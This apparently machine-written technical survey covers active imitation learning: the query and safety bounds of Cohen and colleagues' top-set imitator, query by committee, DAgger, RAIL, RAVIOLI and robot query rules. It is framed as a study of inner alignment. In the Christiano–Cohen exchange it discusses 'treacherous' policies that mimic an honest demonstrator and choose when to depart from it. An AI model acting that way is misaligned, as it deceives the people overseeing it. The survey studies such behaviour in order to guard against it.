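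Suppose α is 0.01 and three policies for a driver at a junction have weights of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. The third has less than 1% of the total weight, so only the first two are in the top set. Their probabilities for a left turn are 0.7 and 0.5, and for a right turn 0.3 and 0.5. The imitator uses the lower probability for each turn, so it goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and queries with the remaining probability of 0.2.

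If the driver really turns right 30% of the time, the car now turns right with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, or 1.2 times as often as the driver would. In general, if the true policy is in the top set and the query probability is θ, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. An action the demonstrator never takes, such as running a red light, has probability zero, even if every other policy in the top set gives it a high probability.

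A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, because more policies stay in the top set and any one of them can lower an action's probability. The top set never has more than 1/α members, since the policy ranked nth can't have more than 1/n of the combined weight of the top n.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true policy, |A| the number of actions, and θₜ the query probability at step t. Theorem 2 in the paper states that the true policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least

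1 − α/w.

The true policy's weight can fall by chance, but the inverse of that weight never rises on average. This inverse starts at 1/w, so the probability that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. The true policy is in the top set as long as its weight is at least α.

Theorem 1 limits the queries:

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

If the imitator saw the demonstrator's choice at every step, the same argument would limit the sum of θₜ², because policies that keep disagreeing must keep making errors, which reduce their weight. But the imitator sees a choice only with probability θₜ, which adds another factor of θₜ and gives the cube. The α⁻³ includes a factor of 1/α² because a policy with a small share of the combined weight can be wrong by a lot without moving the weighted average much, and the error is squared. The remaining factor of 1/α arises because there can be 1/α such policies.

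The paper's last main result, Theorem 5, concerns whole sequences of events. If an event would have been very unlikely over t steps with the demonstrator acting throughout, it stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, provided the true policy stays in the top set and the world responds the same way whoever acts. The bound on the event's probability with the imitator in charge is loose. For a fixed t, it eventually shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's probability under the demonstrator, so if that probability has twice as many zeros after the decimal point, the bound is about eight times smaller.

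### From cubes to a number of queries

A limit on cubes can hide many queries. A query probability of 1% adds only one millionth per step, so a million such steps add 1 to the sum of cubes but produce 10,000 queries. Hölder's inequality converts one into the other. If S is the limit on the expected sum of cubes, the expected number of queries in T steps is at most

T^(2/3) · S^(1/3).

If S were 1,000, this would allow 100,000 queries in a million steps (10%) and ten million in a billion steps (1%). The share of steps with a query goes to zero, but the total can grow without limit, whereas a KWIK bound caps the total.

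### Half a million policies for a travel agent

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who arranges restaurants for three clients. For each request, the agent says yes or no to each of four features, such as a Michelin star. This gives 16 possible recommendations, and "do nothing" is a 17th action. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the 12 client–feature pairs give 3¹² = 531,441 policies.

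Over 20 runs with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made about 487 ± 53 queries per run of 32,768 steps. Only three in eight steps involve a client, so it queried on about 4% of requests. No clients quit, which they do if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under their own.

At step 1,000 of one run, the leading policy gave one recommendation to the second client a probability of 2/9, but policies in the top set ranged from 1/9 to 4/9, so the imitator cautiously used the lowest value, 1/9. Repeating this calculation for all 16 recommendations with the paper's weights gives a total of 10/27. The imitator would therefore query with the remaining probability of 17/27, or on 63% of that client's requests then, even though the leading value for each of the client's features was already more than 200,000 times as likely as any other.

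To evaluate Theorem 1 we need w. The reported weights fit a uniform prior. For example, after 44 yes answers in a row for one feature, the weight on 2/3 relative to the weight on 1 is (2/3)⁴⁴, with no sign that either started ahead. So w is 1/531,441, and the limit on the sum of cubes is

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

Hölder's inequality converts that into a limit of 6 × 10¹⁹ queries in a run of 32,768 steps. The limit falls below one query per step only in runs longer than 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. Theorem 2 gives a much better guarantee here, that the true policy drops out of the top set with probability at most five in a billion.

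The tiny α only partly explains why the limit is so large. If the designer accepts a 5% chance of losing the true policy, α can rise to about 10⁻⁷, but the limit is still about 3 × 10²⁹. For a fixed chance of failure, α has to shrink in proportion to w, so the limit grows as 1/w⁴. Doubling the number of equally likely policies therefore multiplies the limit by 16.

A rough calculation explains the 487. To drop a policy that has one feature wrong, the imitator must reduce that policy's weight to 10⁻¹⁴ of the total, which takes about 46.5 halvings. When the choice is between 1/3 and 2/3, each query achieves a third of a halving on average, so about 140 queries are enough. Three clients need about 420, plus some extra because the slowest of a client's four features determines when the queries stop. Squaring α to 10⁻²⁸ would roughly double this count but multiply the limit in Theorem 1 by 10⁴².

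So the theorem can't be used to estimate how often the imitator queries in a problem like this one. But this problem is also easy, because the agent's habits never change, every query about a client gives information about all four features, and the wrong policies are wrong often enough for the evidence to accumulate quickly.

### How much of the limit is unavoidable?

Michael Cohen presented the work in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with a hard case. His example has N equally likely policies and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On each decision, one policy disagrees with all the others, and on exactly one decision the dissenter is right. The learner doesn't know which decision that is, so it has to query every time. A query usually eliminates only one policy, so the learner makes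 about N queries, or 1/w.

This is the same difficulty that enumeration has with singletons, so a prior doesn't remove it. For a class of 531,441 policies, half a million queries can be necessary. The gap between 487 and half a million reflects how easy the travel agent is to learn. It is an open question whether the remaining gap, up to 10²⁹ or 10⁵⁰, comes from the algorithm or only from the proof. Cohen agreed that the dependence could be no better than 1/w and that the proven dependence was worse. The post says that the bounds could probably be made much tighter.

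The paper suggests a partial remedy, in which the imitator starts with many consecutive queries and the designer treats the resulting weights as a new prior. This helps if many wrong policies err early, because the true policy's weight then grows exponentially, but it hardly helps in Christiano's case. For the travel agent, one policy already had about 80% of the weight by step 1,000. If that policy is the true one and the analysis restarts from there with a 5% chance of failure, the limit drops to about 11 million, which is much lower but still hundreds of times the length of the run.

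An ordinary Bayesian predictor, which averages over all policies, would avoid the 1/w, since its total prediction error grows only like log(1/w). But in an unfamiliar situation, the average leaves some probability on actions the demonstrator would never take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that an agent trained for reward can exploit this even when a penalty keeps it close to the average. They propose using the top-set imitator as the baseline instead, since its probabilities almost certainly never exceed the demonstrator's. They rely on the 2022 query bound without tightening it, and don't yet know how to approximate the imitator with a practical amount of computation.

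Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use reasoning similar to the 2022 paper's safety argument. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight stays above δ times its prior weight, and use this to bound the probability that an action causes harm. The α⁻³ and the 1/w in the 2022 paper's query bound remain.

The most promising idea for reducing the number of queries is a sketch that Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, posted in the same discussion. It assumes that there are two actions, that policies are deterministic, and that the truly dangerous policies have a combined prior weight of at most m. The learner first discards every policy with a prior weight below some limit that the true policy is known to exceed. It then answers only if all the surviving policies agree or if one action leads by more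 than m in weight, which is a larger lead than the dangerous policies could produce by themselves.

While the surviving weight is well above m, a query happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each one removes about half the weight. After roughly log₂(1/m) queries the surviving weight is close to m. If the lower limit on prior weights is w, at most about m/w policies are left, and each further query removes at least one of them. The total is on the order of

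log(1/m) + m/w.

With m at one in a million and w at one in a billion, that is about 1,000 queries instead of a billion.

Christiano accepted the argument for demonstrators whose choices aren't random, and guessed that random ones would require about (m/w)² queries. But he doubted that m/w is small. If a policy takes a trillion bits to write down, he wouldn't be surprised if the honest version took 100 bits more than a treacherous one. With a prior that halves for every extra bit, m/w would then be around 2¹⁰⁰. Cohen's best guess was that the honest version is shorter, because a treacherous policy has to work out the honest answer and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. They disagree about which programs are short, and a better proof of the query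 bound wouldn't settle that.

### Query by committee

All the guarantees so far hold whichever hypothesis is true. An older Bayesian method, query by committee, has a guarantee that averages over the prior as well. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed it in 1992, and Freund, Seung and colleagues worked out the general theory in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (1997). They assume that the true hypothesis is drawn at random from a prior the learner knows, that inputs are random, and that yes-or-no labels have no noise.

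For each input, the learner draws two rules at random from the version space, in proportion to their prior weight, and queries the label only if the two disagree. If rules with a share F of the weight predict yes, the query probability is 2F(1 − F). That is 50% for an even split, 18% for a 90/10 split, and 2% for a 99/1 split. Enumeration would query in all three cases.

The learner can also use the committee to decide when to stop. Given the labels so far, the true rule has the same distribution as either committee member, because all three are draws from the same prior. The probability that the members disagree on the next input therefore equals the probability that a randomly drawn rule gets it wrong. After 50 queries, with a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.05, the learner stops once the members have agreed about 1,200 times in a row. If the prior is wrong, this reasoning fails, and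 the two members can keep making the same mistake indefinitely.

Freund and colleagues measure progress in bits, where a label that halves the weight of the version space gains one bit. They warn that this measure alone can mislead. Suppose a clerk has separate cutoffs for two kinds of application. A learner that makes up its own questions could gain a full bit each time by asking only about the first kind, and would never find the second cutoff. A committee takes its questions from the real stream of cases, so it also finds disagreements about the second kind.

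Their main theorem covers classes in which each query gains at least g bits of information on average. One such class consists of rules that label a case positive when w·x is at least t, where w is a hidden vector and each case consists of x and t. If the vector and the cases are uniformly distributed, g is at least 0.672 in any number of dimensions. With ten dimensions and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees an error rate below 1% after at most about 3,700 labels, chosen from up to 83 million cases. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold, to below 0.01%, raises the label limit by only about a fifth, to about 4,500.

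But the failure probability δ is taken over the random draw of the true rule as well as the draw of the cases. If one clerk in 100 follows an unusual rule, the guarantee can fail for that clerk every time and still hold with 95% probability overall.

### Averaging 1/w and averaging log(1/w)

| | KWIK learner | Top-set imitator | Query by committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit depends on | the class | the true policy's prior weight | the class and the bits gained per query |
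| It holds for | every hypothesis in the class | every policy with positive prior weight | a random draw from the prior |
| Inputs | any | any | random |
| What it limits | abstentions | sum of cubed query probabilities | labels needed to reach a given error rate |

It may seem that a limit for each hypothesis could be turned into an average by weighting each one by its prior. Whether this works depends on the form of the limit. If the limit is proportional to 1/w, the average over hypotheses h is

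Σ w(h) · 1/w(h) = Σ 1 = N,

where N is the number of hypotheses. Each one contributes exactly 1, however unlikely it is, so an infinite class has an infinite average. If the limit is proportional to log₂(1/w), the average is

Σ w(h) · log₂(1/w(h)),

which is the entropy of the prior, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits.

| Prior | Average of 1/w | Average of log₂(1/w) |
|---|---|---|
| 531,441 equally likely hypotheses | 531,441 | 19 |
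| Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on | infinite | 2 |
| Weights proportional to 1/(n log² n), for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on | infinite | infinite |

When labels are noise-free, identifying hypothesis h takes log₂(1/w(h)) bits in total, so the entropy of the weights is the expected number of bits needed. If every query gains at least g bits on average, the expected number of queries is at most the entropy divided by g. For example, an infinite class with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has an entropy of 2 bits, so at half a bit per query it takes at most four queries on average. This bound does not limit the number of queries in Christiano's case, because nearly every query there gains almost no information.

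The top-set imitator's query limit contains 1/w, so its average over the prior is infinite whenever the class is infinite. Even a designer who is sure that the demonstrator is a random draw from the prior can't get a finite bound on the expected number of queries from Theorem 1. In contrast, a finite average over the prior always gives a finite bound for each hypothesis with positive weight. If the average number of queries is A, a hypothesis of weight w needs at most A/w queries, because it alone contributes w times its number of queries to the average.

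### When each promise is the stronger one

KWIK bounds are better when the class has a simple structure, because they don't depend on the number of hypotheses. Suppose a linear function has ten weights, each with 1,000 possible values, and all 10³⁰ combinations are equally likely. A KWIK learner with noise-free labels abstains at most ten times. The entropy is about 100 bits, and 1/w is 10³⁰ before accounting for α. KWIK bounds also don't require a prior, so a wrong prior can't spoil them.

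The prior-weighted guarantee is useful for classes with no such structure, where the KWIK bound is infinite. It gives a much better limit when the demonstrator's policy is a short program than when it is a long one. But the designer has to fix α without knowing w. To keep the failure probability to at most 5%, Theorem 2 requires w to be at least 20α. Since the prior weights add up to 1, at most 1/(20α) policies can qualify. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, that is at most 5 trillion policies out of an infinite class. For the rest, the theorem's bound on the chance that the true policy drops out is above 5%. Cohen and colleagues can't offer general advice on estimating w, because it depends entirely on the prior.

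Averaging over the prior allows the fewest queries, but only by accepting errors on rare hypotheses. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely rules, each of which labels a different one of 1,000 inputs "yes" and the rest "no". A KWIK learner may abstain 999 times but never errs. For the top-set imitator with a 5% chance of failure, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 4 × 10¹⁷. A two-member committee queries about twice per 1,000 random inputs and almost certainly predicts "no" on the one "yes" input, though its error rate is still only about 0.2%.

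If a company trains one imitator for each of 1,000 clerks, and its prior reflects how clerks really differ, the average number of queries and errors per clerk may be the right thing to control, because it determines the totals. A low average gives little assurance when there is a single demonstrator whose rare yes prevents a disaster, because the imitator could still miss that yes.

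## What carries over when the learner's own actions decide what it sees next?

A driver who stays in the middle of the lane never shows an imitator how to get back from the shoulder. If the imitator drifts onto the shoulder, its data doesn't cover the situation, so its next action is likely to be wrong too. A spam filter doesn't have this problem, because its mistakes don't change which emails arrive next. An imitator's inputs depend on its own earlier actions, so they are not independent draws from one distribution.

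### One error leads to more

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes what happens if a designer treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning and ignores how the learner's actions affect what it sees next. Suppose each run of a task lasts H steps, and the imitator errs with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator meets. When the imitator acts alone, its expected number of errors can grow like H²ε instead of Hε.

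For example, with ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the imitator would make 0.1 errors per run on average if errors had no consequences. If every action after the first error is also wrong, the average is about 4.9.

The quadratic growth comes from measuring errors per step. When the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, whole runs can serve as the random inputs, since each run starts afresh. An imitator that makes no error follows the demonstrator's route exactly, so it only needs a low chance of disagreeing anywhere along that route. With 1,000 candidate policies, about 990 demonstrated runs are enough to reduce that chance to 1% with 95% confidence, however long each run is. Foster and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in 2024, which Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) list in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*. The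 demonstrator still has to act on every step, though, so 990 runs of 100 steps require 99,000 actions.

### Which guarantees survive

KWIK bounds and SAGE's bounds hold against any adversary that chooses inputs adaptively. They therefore also hold when an imitator's actions affect what it sees next, because the world's response to those actions is one way such an adversary could choose the next input.

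Guarantees for random inputs fail because changing the imitator's policy changes the distribution of its inputs. Suppose a driver brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than some cutoff, and the imitator has seen the driver brake at 20 meters and not brake at 30. The imitator keeps closing in as long as it is sure that braking is unnecessary, so it soon reaches 29 meters, where it must defer, then 28, and so on. With distances in whole meters, it may defer nine times on a single approach. The imitator's own driving produces the worst possible order for learning a threshold. With random distances, deferrals would soon become rare.

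A guarantee against an oblivious adversary doesn't cover inputs that depend on the learner's actions either, because such an adversary must fix the whole input sequence before the first action. Blanchard and colleagues' general result for streams where the learner doesn't know the distribution of the genuine inputs therefore doesn't apply here.

Even when a regret bound still holds, it may guarantee less than it seems to. In selective sampling, regret compares the learner with a reference rule only on the situations the learner reached. Suppose a car takes one wrong turn, onto a road the demonstrator would never have been on, and then drives for 50 steps just as the demonstrator would there. Its regret includes only the wrong turn.

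A KWIK imitator avoids this difficulty when labels have no noise. It always takes the demonstrator's action, so it never leaves the demonstrator's route, and its total deferrals across all runs stay within the KWIK bound. An imitator that makes at most k mistakes can leave the route at most k times, and each departure affects at most the rest of one run. With 20 mistakes and runs of 100 steps, at most 2,000 steps go off course, however many runs there are. This calculation depends on restarts, which Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian imitator doesn't need.

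### Someone has to notice the mistakes

A mistake bound also depends on the learner being told when it is wrong. If nobody corrects the guesser with the 20-box form, it keeps its faulty list of required boxes. It can then reject the same valid form every day and exceed its limit of 20 wrong rejections.

Spot checks are a partial solution. If a supervisor checks a random 5% of decisions, they catch one mistake in 20 on average, so the limit on the expected number of mistakes rises from 20 to 400.

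KWIK learners and selective samplers don't need this help, because they learn only from labels they get by deferring or asking.

| Type of guarantee | Inputs it allows | Does it carry over to an imitator acting alone? |
|---|---|---|
| KWIK | any | yes |
| Selective sampling against an adaptive adversary | any | yes, but regret covers only the situations the imitator reached |
| Mistake-bounded with abstention | any | only if someone reports mistakes |
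| PAC learning, query by committee | random | only if the learner can sample from a fixed policy |

### DAgger: label everything the imitator sees

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects labels in the situations where the imitator's own actions lead. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

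1. Record some of the demonstrator's runs and train a policy on them.
2. Let that policy act, and ask the demonstrator what they would have done in every situation it reached.
3. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The analysis treats each repetition as one round of online learning. The loss in a round is the current policy's error rate in the situations that policy visits. These losses shift as the policy changes, but a no-regret learner's guarantee holds for any sequence of losses. After N rounds, the average loss is therefore at most ε_N, the average loss of the best single policy on all the situations visited, plus a term that shrinks to zero as N grows. At least one of the N policies must do at least as well as the average.

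To turn this error rate into a cost, Ross and colleagues imagine the demonstrator taking over a little later each time. Letting the imitator act for one more step adds at most u times its chance of disagreeing on that step, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts from then on. Over a whole run the extra cost is at most

uHε_N + a constant,

after on the order of uH rounds, ignoring logarithms.

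With H = 100 and ε_N = 0.001, the first term is 0.3 if the demonstrator needs at most three steps to repair a mistake (u = 3). If a mistake can ruin the whole run, u is about 100 and the term is 10, which is no better than the H²ε bound for ordinary supervised learning. DAgger therefore helps most when the demonstrator could recover from the imitator's mistakes.

It also needs many labels. With u = 3, the analysis requires about 300 rounds, again ignoring constants. At 100 steps per run, that is 30,000 labels even with one run per round.

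### Asking about fewer situations

In *Active Imitation Learning*, Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) wanted to ask the demonstrator only about informative situations. Active learning methods normally choose their questions from a large unlabeled sample of the relevant inputs. In imitation learning, those inputs are the situations the demonstrator would meet, and collecting them would require the demonstrator to act, which is the effort the method is supposed to save.

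In each of H rounds, the RAIL algorithm runs the policy from the previous round in a simulator, collects the situations that come up, and has an active learner choose which ones the demonstrator should label. The policy stays fixed within a round and every simulated run starts afresh, so the algorithm can draw independent samples, and guarantees for random inputs apply to that round.

The starting policy may be arbitrary, so it may reach situations very different from the demonstrator's. But every policy faces the same starting situations, so the imitator can learn the first step in the first round. It then tends to reach the right kind of situation for its second step, which it can learn in the next round. If the task has H steps and each round's error rate is at most e, then after t rounds the policy matches the demonstrator for the first t steps with probability at least 1 − tHe. After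 H rounds, the chance of any disagreement is at most H²e, and the loss of reward is at most H³e when each step is worth up to 1.

For a total loss of at most ε, RAIL needs on the order of

H log(H³/ε)

labels in favorable cases, compared with H³/ε for the standard analysis of passive learning from complete demonstrations. With H = 100 and ε = 1, these expressions are about 1,400 and a million. The comparison flatters RAIL somewhat. The whole-run argument gives 99,000 labels for the same loss with 1,000 candidate policies, and the figure of 1,400 leaves out constants that depend on the policy class.

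The favorable cases require a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is in the class, and a finite disagreement coefficient in every round. In the worst case, RAIL can need about H times as many labels as passive learning. Judah and colleagues left open whether any method can save as many labels in the favorable cases without that risk.

*Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) tested a practical version that makes one query at a time. The method trains a committee of five policies and queries a situation that is common in their simulated runs and on which they disagree. In balancing a pole on a moving cart, it reached the best possible performance after 30 to 35 queries, while passive learning took about 100 to get close. A committee that didn't account for how common each situation was did poorly, because it queried situations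 where the pole had already fallen too far to save.

Another method in the comparison asked for a label whenever its confidence fell below an automatically chosen threshold. It learned quickly but became confident too soon, stopped asking, and never reached the best performance. An imitator can't detect this failure by itself, because it gets no more labels once it stops asking.

### A demonstrator who steps in when the student is too pessimistic

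In Walsh and colleagues' apprenticeship method, the demonstrator decides when to help. The student learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Unlike a pure imitator, the student sees rewards and may outperform the demonstrator.

Where a KWIK learner can learn part of the model efficiently, the student assumes that anything the learner answers with "I don't know" has high reward, and so explores it. For rules such as conjunctions, which could take a KWIK learner exponentially long, the student uses a mistake-bound learner that assumes an action will fail until it sees otherwise. Because of this assumption, the student might never try to open a combination lock. If the lock has 20 two-way switches, finding the right setting by trial and error could take about a million attempts, but a single demonstration reveals it.

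Before each run, the student reports how much reward it expects. The demonstrator shows it a run only if that estimate is clearly less than the demonstrator could get. An overconfident student gets no demonstration, since it will try its plan and learn from the result. The number of demonstrations is then at most polynomial in the accuracy parameters and the number of pessimistic mistakes the student makes (those that make it undervalue a policy).

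In a simulated block-stacking task, the student had to learn when each action was possible and how often it succeeded. In all but two of 30 trials, it needed one demonstration to learn the conditions, then worked out the probabilities by itself. A student with only mistake-bound learners kept receiving demonstrations for several more runs, while one with only KWIK learners received none and spent an exponentially long time exploring.

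This guarantee doesn't transfer to an imitator without rewards. The student's KWIK learners predict the world's behavior rather than the demonstrator's actions, and when they are uncertain, the student explores, whereas a cautious imitator would defer. The demonstrator can detect the student's pessimism only because their forecasts use the same measure of reward.

### RAVIOLI: selective sampling over whole runs

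SAGE's guarantee covers individual decisions. Sekhari and colleagues extended it to complete runs of H steps with an algorithm called RAVIOLI, which in effect uses a separate copy of SAGE for each step. Each copy has its own function class and regression oracle, chooses the action at its step, and determines whether to query the demonstrator for an action. As with SAGE, the answers may be noisy, and the target is the policy that always takes the demonstrator's most likely action.

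Let T_h be the number of runs in which the target policy would reach a situation with a margin of at most ε at step h. Apart from constants and logarithms, RAVIOLI's total loss of reward compared with the target policy is at most

H(T₁ + … + T_H) + (H/ε²)(Reg₁ + … + Reg_H),

and its number of queries is at most

H(T₁ + … + T_H) + (H/ε²)(Reg₁E₁ + … + Reg_H E_H),

where Reg_h and E_h are the oracle's regret and the eluder dimension for step h. Both bounds hold for every ε, even if the world's response to each action changes from run to run in an adversarial way.

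The T_h terms count only situations on the target policy's path. The imitator starts on that path and can leave it only by taking a wrong action. If the margin at that point is at most ε, T_h already counts the run. If the margin is larger, the estimate must have been substantially wrong, which can happen only about Reg_h/ε² times at step h. After leaving the path, the imitator may lose up to H units of reward and ask up to H questions. The factor H in the bounds already covers these losses and questions, so the bounds don't depend on how uncertain the demonstrator would be in the situations that follow.

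Assuming that the expert has clear answers in the situations it would reach itself is more realistic than assuming it has them everywhere. A driver may know what to do on their normal route but have no idea how to handle a skid they would never have got into. Directly combining DAgger's analysis with SAGE would require the expert to have large margins, meaning clear answers, wherever the imitator goes, including in the skid.

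Suppose runs have ten steps, each step has 1,000 candidate functions and an eluder dimension of 10, and every margin on the target path is above 0.3. Ignoring constants, the loss bound is then about 7,700 and the query bound about 77,000. The learner could therefore query on up to 77% of steps over 10,000 runs, but on less than 1% over a million runs, because both bounds grow with the number of runs only through logarithmic factors.

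### When watching isn't enough

Sekhari and colleagues prove that learning only by watching a noisy demonstrator can take exponentially many runs. For some problems with margins above 1/4 along the target policy's path, any such learner needs on the order of 2^H runs, where H is the number of steps per run, to get within 1/8 of the target policy's reward.

For example, a driver on a route with 50 junctions might take their preferred turn at each one with probability 0.75. Any other turn leads to roads that never rejoin the route, so the driver reaches the last junction only about once in 1.3 million runs. If their behavior elsewhere gives no information about that junction, an observer may need that many runs to see a single relevant example.

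An imitator that can ask questions travels the route itself, asking about each junction until it knows the preferred turn and then moving on to the next. About 56 labels per junction, or 2,800 in total, are enough to get all 50 turns right with 95% confidence.

However, the exponential gap depends on what the imitator is trying to achieve. Li, Zhou and Zhang list a result for random demonstrators in which the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies and with 1/ε². In that result, the imitator's goal is to match the demonstrator's actual average reward, slips included. The driver hardly ever completes the preferred route, so an imitator can match their performance without knowing the last turn. The gap is therefore a reason to ask questions when the aim is to improve on a noisy demonstrator by removing the noise, but not when it is to reproduce their behavior.

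Sekhari and colleagues tested RAVIOLI on Cartpole, a pole-balancing task with a maximum reward of 500. They trained a policy that earned the maximum reward and always kept the cart within two units of the center. The simulated demonstrator copied this policy inside that range and acted at random outside it. The theory allows for such a demonstrator, whose answers are reliable only on the target path. RAVIOLI learned more slowly than DAgger but made significantly fewer queries. For a given number of queries, it also did better than a version that asked at every step, even when that version received noise-free answers.

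When there were two, three or five demonstrators, each was reliable only in its own part of the range. RAVIOLI still beat the version that asked at every step when both received noisy answers, but not when that version received noise-free answers.

The experiment used a neural network with four hidden units, for which the exact confidence width is hard to compute. Sekhari and colleagues replaced the width with an approximation that has an adjustable constant. Results were poor when the constant was 1 and fairly similar across large values. The theorem doesn't cover this approximate test.

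### Query rules in recent robot experiments

Recent robotics work generally uses query rules that are easier to compute. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) introduces CRSAIL, which requests a label only when a situation is far from those the demonstrator has already labeled. It measures the distance to the fifth-nearest labeled situation. To set the threshold, it runs an initial imitator, records these distances, and picks a value that a chosen share α of them exceed. After each later run, the demonstrator labels the situations whose distances exceed the threshold.

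The baselines were DAgger, EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger. The last two train several policies and query the expert when the policies disagree, and ThriftyDAgger also estimates the risk of failure. The table compares total queries, averaged over 25 runs per task.

| Simulated task | CRSAIL's queries as a share of DAgger's | Compared with the baseline that asked least |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a double pendulum | 3.4% | 65% fewer |
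| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 28.3% | 48% fewer |
| Hopping on one leg | 36.7% | 33% more |

CRSAIL reached at least 95% of the demonstrator's reward in every run on the first two tasks and in 24 of 25 runs on the third. The demonstrator in the hopping task often fell, so unfamiliarity was a less reliable sign that the imitator needed help.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that would limit the share of queries to about α if later situations resembled the calibration data. Firouzkouhi and colleagues call this an idealized reference, because consecutive situations are correlated and the policy keeps changing. The guarantee fails for the same reason as the others that assume random inputs. Even if it held, it would be weak here, because α = 0.93 on the first two tasks allows queries in about 93% of situations, and the guarantee doesn't limit errors.

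If labels arrived one at a time, a distance rule would allow at most five in any region narrower than the threshold, whatever the order of inputs. The rule resembles the KWIK learner that memorizes labels and has the same weakness, because the limit on total labels grows with the number of regions. Dividing each of the pendulum task's nine input dimensions into ten intervals gives a billion regions.

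*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) trains a second network to predict when the imitator's action would differ from the demonstrator's. The method, AIM, also spreads the network's high scores back to earlier situations, so the imitator can ask for help before it goes wrong. When the score is high enough, the demonstrator takes over until the two agree again. To provide initial training data, the demonstrator watches the first two runs in full and intervenes when needed.

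AIM was tested in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and MiniGrid, a grid of rooms, with the demonstrator limited to 2,000 steps.

| Method | Success in MetaDrive | Success in MiniGrid | Demonstrator steps used in MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDAgger | 60% | 38% | 2,000 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 42% | 2,000 |
| AIM | 82% | 63% | 400 |
| Demonstrator | 84% | 78% | n/a |

In MiniGrid, AIM used 80% less of the demonstrator's time than either baseline. In MetaDrive, AIM and the baselines all used nearly the whole allowance, but AIM learned much more from it. The demonstrator was in control for 24% of AIM's steps, slightly more than the 21% for ThriftyDAgger.

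AIM has no guarantee that it will ask for help when it should. Cai and colleagues cite a performance guarantee for the rule that ends a takeover, which holds if the tolerance for differences between the demonstrator's and imitator's actions is small enough. But the network that starts a takeover learns about disagreements only from situations where the demonstrator has acted, and must extrapolate to the rest. It can therefore miss a new kind of mistake, leaving the imitator to act alone.

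Both 2025 papers used trained policies as demonstrators, so neither shows how tired or inconsistent people would respond to these requests.

### Labeling and taking over

Once training is under way with DAgger, RAIL, RAVIOLI or CRSAIL, the demonstrator only has to provide labels, and can often do so after the run. But the imitator has already acted by then, so labeling can't prevent the error that prompted the question. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a road it may be better for the demonstrator to take over, as they do with AIM or a KWIK imitator that defers.

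If labels are noise-free and the demonstrator takes over whenever a KWIK imitator outputs "I don't know", every run stays on the demonstrator's route. If the imitator instead guesses and gets the label afterwards, each wrong guess can take the rest of the run off that route. With a KWIK bound of 99 and runs of 100 steps, up to 9,900 steps could be off the route.

Having the demonstrator take over also records what they really do, while labeling may require them to imagine a situation they would never have got into. But an imitator that always hands over control in time never encounters the consequences of its own errors, so it won't have learned how to recover if the demonstrator later leaves it to work alone.

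RAVIOLI's analysis also changes when a noisy demonstrator takes over. The demonstrator may choose one of their less likely actions and lead the run away from the target path, and close decisions in the situations that follow would add to the query count. An imitator meant to reproduce all of the demonstrator's behavior has to learn what to do in those situations too.

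## Can asking for help prevent irreversible mistakes?

The analyses of DAgger and RAVIOLI assume that every run starts afresh, but an imitator can't start another run after a fatal crash. Regret bounds can miss this problem, because average regret can shrink while the chance of disaster grows. Suppose an imitator makes √T mistakes in T rounds, and each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal. As T grows from 10,000 to a million, its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But its mistakes increase from 100 to 1,000, and its chance of avoiding a fatal one drops from 37% to 0.004%.

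### The product of payoffs

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) make the objective the chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. In each round the learner either acts or asks the demonstrator, whom they call a mentor, to choose the action. The payoff μₜ(x, a) is the chance that action a in situation x avoids catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. For example, a payoff of 0.9999 in each of 1,000 rounds gives a chance of about 90%.

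If π is the demonstrator's policy and aₜ the action in round t, the regret is

log Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − log Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, aₜ).

A regret of 0.01 means that the learner's chance of avoiding an irreversible mistake is about 1% lower than the demonstrator's would be in the same situations. Total regret must approach zero here as T increases, whereas ordinary online learning only requires it to grow more slowly than T. The number of queries must also grow more slowly than T.

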